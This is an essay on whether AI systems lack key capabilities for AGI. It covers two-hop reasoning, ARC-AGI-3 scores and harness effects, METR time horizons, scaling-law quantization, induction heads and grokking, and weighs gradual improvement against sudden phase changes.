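Suppose one document in a model's training data states that Ilse Korda works for Branwick Mills, and another states that Branwick Mills has its head office in Turku. To name the city where Korda's employer has its head office, the model must connect Korda to the company and the company to Turku. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning.

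A model that writes out its thinking can first write "Branwick Mills", and then it only has to answer a simple question about a company already named in its context. In the harder version, the model must name the city immediately, so it has to identify the company and use it internally without writing it down. People who expect AGI to know that B is A would probably expect this too, since both abilities are ways of using what one already knows.

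It is hard to test whether a model can combine two facts. A model asked about a real person may have read the combined fact somewhere, or may guess from the person's surname or country. Recall errors can also look like reasoning errors. If a model recalls each fact correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will recall both only 64% of the time, so it would get about a third of the questions wrong even if its reasoning were perfect.

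Balesni and Korbak (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts to rule out memorised answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned separately, but they could combine two facts that had appeared together in training or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. Balesni and Korbak conclude that language models are undeniably capable of two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps, but say it is unclear how the ability grows with model size.

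A list of missing capabilities should therefore include the failure to combine stored facts, but only for facts that are new to the model and were learned separately. Duplicated storage, one proposed cause of the reversal curse, might explain the pattern. If the lower layers of a network work out who the employer is, the fact about the employer's head office has to be available in the layers above. Facts about a real company that appears in thousands of documents may be stored in many layers, while facts about an invented company from a few sentences may not be. Balesni and Korbak's results fit this account but don't establish it.

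Putting both facts in the prompt helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. For example, a prompt might state that Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, then add that Rex is a dog and all dogs are loyal. To find the cause, they trained a small three-layer transformer on artificial problems of this kind. It guessed among the possible answers for a long time, then abruptly learned to ignore the distractions and reached 100% accuracy.

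### Adapting to unfamiliar tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues allot one of their 100 points to adaptation, which they test with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and must work it out by being told only whether each choice was right. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

ARC Prize considers this ability central to AGI. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, while the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. According to the winner's press release,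 *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how the scoring worked at launch. For each level that the AI completes,

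score = (human moves / AI moves)^2, up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs 20 moves where the person needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The square makes it nearly worthless to try everything until something works. It also means that a score of 1% doesn't mean the AI finished one level in a hundred.

People could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games. The best AI score at launch was 0.37%, or 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its paper in April. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly.

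| Model and date of score (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter lets the model use its developer's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the history when it gets long. Only the Standard column is suitable for comparing models. The last two figures in that column, and Gemini's, come second-hand from Faisal's news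 report. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness.

### Whether the ability arrived or only the benchmark fell

In July 2026 ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra, which researchers had not seen a model do on that benchmark before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained the model on similar games, because it developed Opus 5, unlike earlier models, after the benchmark's format had become public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

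A private benchmark somewhat supports this suspicion. Guanghan Ning's Witness also consists of interactive puzzle games, but Opus 5 improved far less on it than on ARC-AGI-3 and statistically tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

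ARC Prize's results table gives another reason for caution. In November 2026 a model named Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. All three benchmarks are meant to measure how well a system handles what it hasn't seen before. If success on the first two had shown a general ability to adapt, the third score should have been much higher. The first two evidently measure something narrower, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 might not show a general ability to adapt either.

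But training on similar puzzles doesn't easily explain everything GPT-6 Astra did. The model had to discover each game's rules, and it did so in fewer moves than most people. It kept track of the game in its own compressed notation, recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. Knowing what puzzle games tend to look like would give a model a head start, but the model would still have to find out how each new game worked. People who have played many video games have the same head start, and we still consider them able to adapt.

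It is reasonable to conclude that Astra has a real new ability, though the benchmark can't show its limits. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a definite goal. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require inventing new ideas. The Witness result for Opus 5 doesn't settle what Astra can do. Astra's scores on private games in several unfamiliar styles would be much better evidence than another point on ARC-AGI-3.

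Lists of missing capabilities can also go out of date within months. A careful author could have written in May 2026 that frontier models score below 1% at learning unfamiliar games, but that claim would have been badly out of date by September.

### Doing without the missing ability

A system with fixed weights, no lasting memory and trouble combining new facts might still do most of the cognitive work that people do, because it can use a substitute for each ability. If it can't reverse a fact stored in its weights, it can search for the sentence and read it, and even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its context. If it can't combine two facts silently, it can write down the intermediate step. It can use notes in place of memory, and a long context can hold the documents that a new employee would spend a week absorbing.

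People constantly rely on written records. Looking up a dose doesn't make someone a worse doctor, and an office that lost its files would stop working even if its employees had excellent memories. Written records also have advantages over memory, because anyone can inspect and correct them and a thousand copies of a system can share them at once.

Gao raised the possibility in 2023 that systems with such gaps could still be surprisingly useful, and later models have provided much more evidence for this. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, yet The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes models of that generation as fantastic at coding and agentic tasks, and says they could refute long-standing mathematical conjectures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had already argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel, that models stuck at the level of 2025,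 without continual learning, would still transform the economy. He expected people to build around what the models can do instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a job designed for a human.

Stronger evidence for this view comes from experiments in which only the workaround changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained between moves and its old context summarised. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The model's low score under that harness was therefore partly due to the loss of its earlier reasoning.

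GPT-6 Astra's results are stronger evidence of this. Under the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, even with the effort set to none. Keeping the model's earlier work raised its score more than letting it think for longer did, and required no change to the weights.

### Long and unfamiliar work

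The usual reply is that workarounds succeed on short or familiar tasks and fail on long, novel ones. To write a useful note, a system has to know what will matter later. It can know this on familiar work because it has seen how such jobs go, but on a new kind of project, a detail that proves crucial in week six may have looked trivial in week one. Some of what people learn is also hard to put into words. An editor who has worked with a writer for a year could leave a successor pages of advice, and the successor would still be worse at the job.

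Retrieval errors also add up. Suppose a task requires a system to consult its notes repeatedly, and it misses something essential 1% of the time. The probability of getting through without a miss is 0.99 to the power of the number of consultations:

| Consultations | Chance of no miss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The figures are illustrative, and they overstate the problem if the system can notice and correct its mistakes. But larger stores of notes may make misses more common. The models that Guo and colleagues tested began to guess when irrelevant premises surrounded the ones they needed, and a year of notes consists mostly of irrelevant premises. Models have improved since early 2025, so this result is a reason to repeat the test at greater length, not a prediction of its outcome.

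A workaround can also hide how much of the thinking people did. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game using a harness that people had built by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had done the adapting for the model. A company that needs an engineer to prepare a system for each new task has a useful tool, but it hasn't automated the work of adapting to new tasks.

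This objection is weaker against the systems of late 2026. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any particular game, and it helped on games that were new to the model. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. In one maze game, Astra built its own workaround as it learned what the task required. It wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' movements, along with a script to check its predictions against the game.

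None of this tests long work, though. The people who played ARC-AGI-3 for comparison attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes per game. Patel's complaint was about work that takes months to learn. The evidence about such work is mostly personal experience, and some of it conflicts with the benchmark results. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older model for most purposes. Astra had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter. One user's preference isn't strong evidence, and he doesn't trace the problem to memory, but it shows that a perfect score on ten-minute games may be a poor guide to usefulness in daily work.

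An experiment could test the two views by giving a fixed model real projects of increasing length, in fields that neither its training nor its tools had prepared it for. If notes and search are enough, its work should be better in the third month than in the first, as a person's would be, and a larger store of notes should help. If they are not enough, its performance should level off early or get worse as the notes pile up, and people would have to keep reorganising them. Researchers would also need to count the hours of human help, since a workaround that depends on an engineer's help can look like an ability of the system.

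AGI may need some of these capabilities and not others. A system that can easily combine two facts by thinking for a few extra words, or reverse a fact by running a search, loses little by lacking the internal ability to do so. Replacing months of experience with notes is much harder. If AGI can't do without one of the five, it is most likely continual learning.

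## The case for gradual improvement

People who expect gradual improvement would say that notes, fine-tuning and long contexts already give today's systems a weak form of continual learning, and that better versions could gradually close the gap with human learning. They see most other missing capabilities the same way, arguing that models usually show a seemingly absent ability occasionally, and show it more often as they improve.

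The case for gradual improvement starts with training loss, the average prediction error that scaling laws describe. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured it on Pythia, a family of open language models. Across the six smaller models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the error by about 17%. The seventh and largest model didn't fit the curve, and the researchers left it out of the calculation.

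Developers still follow this number. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average error. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

### From smooth error to an S-curve

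Loss can fall smoothly while success on a task shoots up, because most tasks need many predictions to be right at once. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long and a single wrong token spoils it. The probabilities of the ten tokens multiply, so if L is the average error per token,

chance of a correct answer = e^(−10 × L)

Suppose also that each tenfold increase in scale halves L, which is much faster than the real rate but keeps the table short.

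| Scale | Error per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 86% |

The error halves in every row, but success barely moves at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. At scale 10, a test of 100 questions has about an even chance of recording no correct answers at all, and the testers might report that the model lacks the ability. If they sampled several thousand answers, or read the probabilities directly, they would see it. (How many of the sudden gains in the literature this explains is disputed.)

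Some figures from real work look like the lower half of such a curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Someone who gave an agent two of the longer tasks in March would probably have seen both fail. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so the rates may not be fully comparable over time.

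### Adding up many separate skills

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain how total error can fall smoothly even if models acquire particular skills abruptly. They conjecture that predicting text breaks down into a great many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact, and another the trick of continuing a numbered list. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. The usefulness of the quanta follows a power law:

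share of predictions that depend on skill k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

If learning any skill removes the same amount of error wherever the skill applies, the avoidable error left after a model learns the first n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

If α = 1, the most common skill accounts for 61% of predictions, the second for 15%, the third for 7% and the twentieth for 0.15%. If every skill also takes the same number of parameters, a model twice as large learns twice as many skills.

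| Skills learned | Avoidable error left | Has skill 5? | Has skill 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | no | no |
| 4 | 13% | no | no |
| 8 | 7.1% | yes | no |
| 16 | 3.7% | yes | no |
| 32 | 1.9% | yes | yes |

Each doubling in size removes nearly half of the remaining error. Someone who had seen only the first three error figures could predict the fourth quite well. Someone looking only at skill 20 would see four failures and then a success. Acquiring that skill lowers the total error by 0.15 percentage points, which is far too little to notice on a graph. If models acquired each skill along an S-curve instead of in one step, the total error would fall even more smoothly.

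Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset out of 500 separate subtasks. Each input was a string of bits with a marker for one subtask, which was to say whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly after a plateau, but at different times, and their average error fell smoothly along a power law. Since the researchers had designed the data as separate skills, the experiment shows only that sudden gains on individual skills can add up to smooth overall improvement.

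"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports how well Pythia models of different sizes predict individual tokens in ordinary text. The error on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The paper uses terms from genetics to describe this difference. A prediction is monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if many skills contribute. There was only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

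The quantization model by itself predicts gradual improvement only in average performance, so gradualists also need the distinction between monogenic and polygenic abilities. A monogenic ability, which depends on a single skill, would arrive suddenly, as people who expect a phase change predict, but a polygenic ability improves a little whenever a model learns one of its component skills. Most of what people want from AGI, such as managing a project for a month, presumably draws on hundreds of skills.

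There is fairly little evidence that real language models learn in quanta. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of a small model's confident predictions into clusters that seemed to use the same skill. Cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 predicted by the theory, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law from assumptions about the data and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with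 more training. Both corrections are compatible with gradual improvement, and the first supports it because it implies that individual skills emerge less suddenly.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting an S-curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

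chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, this ratio makes the slope, β, about 0.86. An agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time would then complete 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and 20-hour tasks 12% of the time. On this curve, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer but never reaches zero, and gradualists think about missing capabilities in general the same way.

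The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length, though. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures may not mean that it lacks the necessary abilities, because METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time.

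Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR's 2025 paper found that they doubled about every seven months. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months. Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold a year, while those that double every four months grow eightfold.

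Greenblatt had thought a sudden leap in 2025 was plausible because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. An eight-hour horizon by August would have been consistent with such a leap. Progress was somewhat faster than before but involved no very large jumps, despite the extra reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. This supports the gradual view, because a sudden leap would have counted against it.

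METR has had trouble measuring newer models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

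How steady the trend looks also depends on the units. METR plots horizons on a scale where every doubling spans the same distance, but doublings may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Uncertainty in the human completion times matters less to the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for it and finds that doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the completion times could still move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

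### The Epoch index and work inside the labs

A single benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, so harder tests still measure progress after models master the easier ones. The index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The Russian report on OpenAI's research gives the most recent figures, which are 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version of the index.

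In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's trend partly because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, but it still shows that the two measures have moved together.

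Anthropic's models may recently have started improving faster than the earlier trend. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI models that help with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by two economists in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's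 research, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

For gradualists, it matters whether the index jumped once or is now rising faster. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Faster growth is still gradual in the sense that each model is a moderate improvement on the last. But extending the old trend from October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the improvement that followed.

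Progress on real work is also slower than the benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project, and an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. The trend is therefore much better evidence about self-contained tasks that a computer can score than about jobs.

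### Many small inventions

METR and Epoch plot capability against time, not model size, so their graphs include the effects of every new method that companies adopted along the way. A straight line on such a graph may reflect many inventions, each too small to bend the line, so it doesn't show that scale alone produced the improvement.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares this with computer graphics. Its author used to attend SIGGRAPH, the field's annual conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's film show included an important effect missing from the year before, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. The images looked astonishingly real until the next year, when someone had worked out how hair flows as people move and the previous year's hair looked cartoonish. Audiences saw realism improve each year because programmers kept adding one algorithm after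 another.

AGI could arrive in much the same way, without any moment that people later recognise as the breakthrough. The essay leaves open whether the path will include "aha" moments or be a long slow grind. Its comparison also weakens the contrast between gradual improvement and algorithmic innovation, since the same history can look gradual to the audience and be a series of inventions to the people doing the work. Someone forecasting only how realistic films will look in five years can ignore the difference, but it matters a lot to someone who needs realistic hair, which looked wrong until somebody wrote an algorithm for it.

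### An average can hide a zero

The whole case for gradual improvement has the same problem, because a steady average can hide an ability that stays at zero, like skill 20 in the table above. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users, and neither figure can be inferred from the overall rate. For one task in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, even though scores on checkable tasks were still rising exponentially.

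The best reply is that the average shows how fast abilities have been arriving, and that few of the abilities on critics' lists have stayed at zero for long. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5 scored zero on only one of them. Broad abilities also depend on many skills, which makes a long period without progress followed by sudden success less likely. Second Thoughts similarly argues that METR's trend is smooth because tasks of every length need a mix of simple and high-level skills, and these mixes overlap.

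Extrapolation works well for an ability such as completing long software projects, where measured success rates are rising. It works badly for two-way inference, where Berglund and colleagues found no trend to extrapolate. They had already used the sensitive test that gradualists recommend, looking for a weak association in GPT-3's probabilities, and found none at any model size.

They can still appeal to the quantization model, in which a model learns a skill once its training data contains enough examples that need it. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and helps with one training sample in a million, a model needs a billion samples to acquire it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast abilities by estimating how often each skill helps in the training data. Text that rewards a model for reversing a fact it has read in only one order may be rare, in which case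 models could still learn reversal, but much later than more commonly needed skills.

However, this assumes that reversal is one skill. If a model stores "A is B" and "B is A" as separate records, each reversed fact is its own quantum, and the model learns it only if the training data includes it. Scores on questions about famous people would then rise gradually as larger datasets added more reversed facts, but a model would still fail on a new fact that appeared in its training data in only one order. Researchers have to test larger models on invented facts to distinguish the two possibilities.

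## The case for a phase change

People who expect a phase change think a network can go a long time without visible progress on a task and then learn it quickly, so they aren't troubled by GPT-3's flat scores on reversed questions.

People use "phase change" for two different events. In the first, a single model gains an ability abruptly during training, so a snapshot from early in the run lacks it and a slightly later one has it. In the second, a finished model has an ability that a slightly smaller one lacks. Either can happen without the other. For example, if models of every size learned something suddenly but early in training, all the finished models would have it, and a plot of the ability against model size would be flat. The evidence for jumps during training is much better, partly because researchers can save hundreds of snapshots from one run but need another run for every extra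 model size.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, uses "phase transition" for both events and doesn't require the change to be discontinuous. A gain that takes 1% of a training run counts as sudden, even if a closer look would show a steep but continuous rise.

### Induction heads

The best-documented jump in language models is in their ability to predict repeated text. Someone who has read the name "Daphne Barrington" once will expect "Barrington" the next time "Daphne" appears. Language models learn to do this with a pair of attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the token the model is processing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how the pair works.

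A head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next one, so the position of "Barrington" carries a record that "Daphne" came just before it. When "Daphne" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that record to locate "Barrington" and makes that token more likely to come next. The procedure works for any tokens, including names that never appeared in training. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the first head's output.

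Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured learning from context by how much lower a model's loss (its prediction error) was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, up from less than 1.2 times before the change. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the large models was 1 or 2% of the training run. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the effect of learning arithmetic would be far too small to see there.

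Some predictions got worse after the change. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" more than once before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" again, which is the kind of mistake an induction head should cause.

The researchers also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. They altered the architecture so that a single head could use information about the previous token. With this change, even one-layer models formed the circuit and learned from context, which they had not done before, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their learning from context. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this last test on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots per run. In those models, induction heads might account for only part of the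 gain.

This jump occurs during training, not as models get larger. The gain was about the same in every model with more than one layer, so comparing small and large models after training would not reveal the jump.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a much longer delay. They trained a small transformer on half of the division table for arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table it barely improved until step 100,000, and needed about a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to this pattern, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the general rule.

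Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that such a network learns. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number.
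2. It combines the values for a and b with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for sines, to get the angle for a + b. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the wrapping happens automatically.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.

A single value of k doesn't separate the right answer from the wrong ones well enough. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the one off by 8 gets 1.4. This is a Fourier method, which represents numbers by waves of different frequencies.

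The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data. It built the circular method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but its answers to new sums stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. It then shed the memorised answers, and its error on new sums suddenly fell. Most of the method was therefore in place before the error fell, and Nanda and colleagues could measure its construction by looking inside the network.

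They think weight decay drove the process. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler solutions. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a large weight survives only if it reduces the error enough. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why this favours the general, circular method over memorising. A network needs more weight for every extra sum it memorises, but the circular method needs the same weight however many sums there are. Suppose memorising takes one unit of weight per 100 sums and the circular method takes 20 units. Memorising then needs less weight below 2,000 sums, and the circular method needs less above. A network trained on more than 2,000 sums will still memorise first if that is quicker to learn, and switch later.

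Varma and colleagues confirmed a surprising prediction of this theory. They took a network that had already learned the general rule and kept training it on a small subset of the sums. When the subset was below a threshold size, the network went back to memorising and its accuracy on new sums fell almost to zero. As the theory predicted, the threshold didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because the network that took a million steps was trained without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that training favours efficient solutions even without weight decay, but less strongly.

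The 2024 paper *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* extends the idea of competing circuits to abilities that appear only in larger models.

### Why half a solution may be worth nothing

In grokking, a general solution replaces a memorised one. Induction heads suggest another mechanism, in which a solution has several parts and reduces the error only when all of them are present.

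A small calculation shows how this produces a jump. Suppose a model's output is a × b, where a and b are the strengths of two parts, and the correct output is 1. Training on the squared error changes the parts at these rates:

a grows at rate b × (1 − ab), and b grows at rate a × (1 − ab)

Both a and b hardly grow while the other is close to zero. The table compares this with a solution with only one part, which grows at rate 1 − a. Every part starts at 0.01, and the percentages give the output as a share of the correct value.

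| Training time | One part | Two parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 64% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94% |

The two-part solution makes almost no visible progress for half of the period, although its parts grow throughout. If one part starts at exactly zero, the other does not grow at first, and if both start at zero, neither ever grows.

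It is less clear how networks get past this early stage. Nanda and colleagues speculate that a network's random starting weights contain faint versions of many possible parts, and that training strengthens the ones that happen to work together. As each part improves, the others become more useful, so progress accelerates.

They also found that sudden learning doesn't require memorisation. They gave a network new five-digit additions at every step, so it couldn't memorise a fixed set of examples. Its error on training and test questions fell together, but still in sudden drops as it learned each digit of the answer. Language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so grokking in the strict sense may be rare in them, but a solution made of several parts could still appear suddenly.

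### From one training run to different model sizes

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect sudden gains in capability during training with sudden gains as models get larger. They studied Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that started from different random weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Models that learned it did so abruptly, but at very different times in different runs. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also generally learned it earlier.

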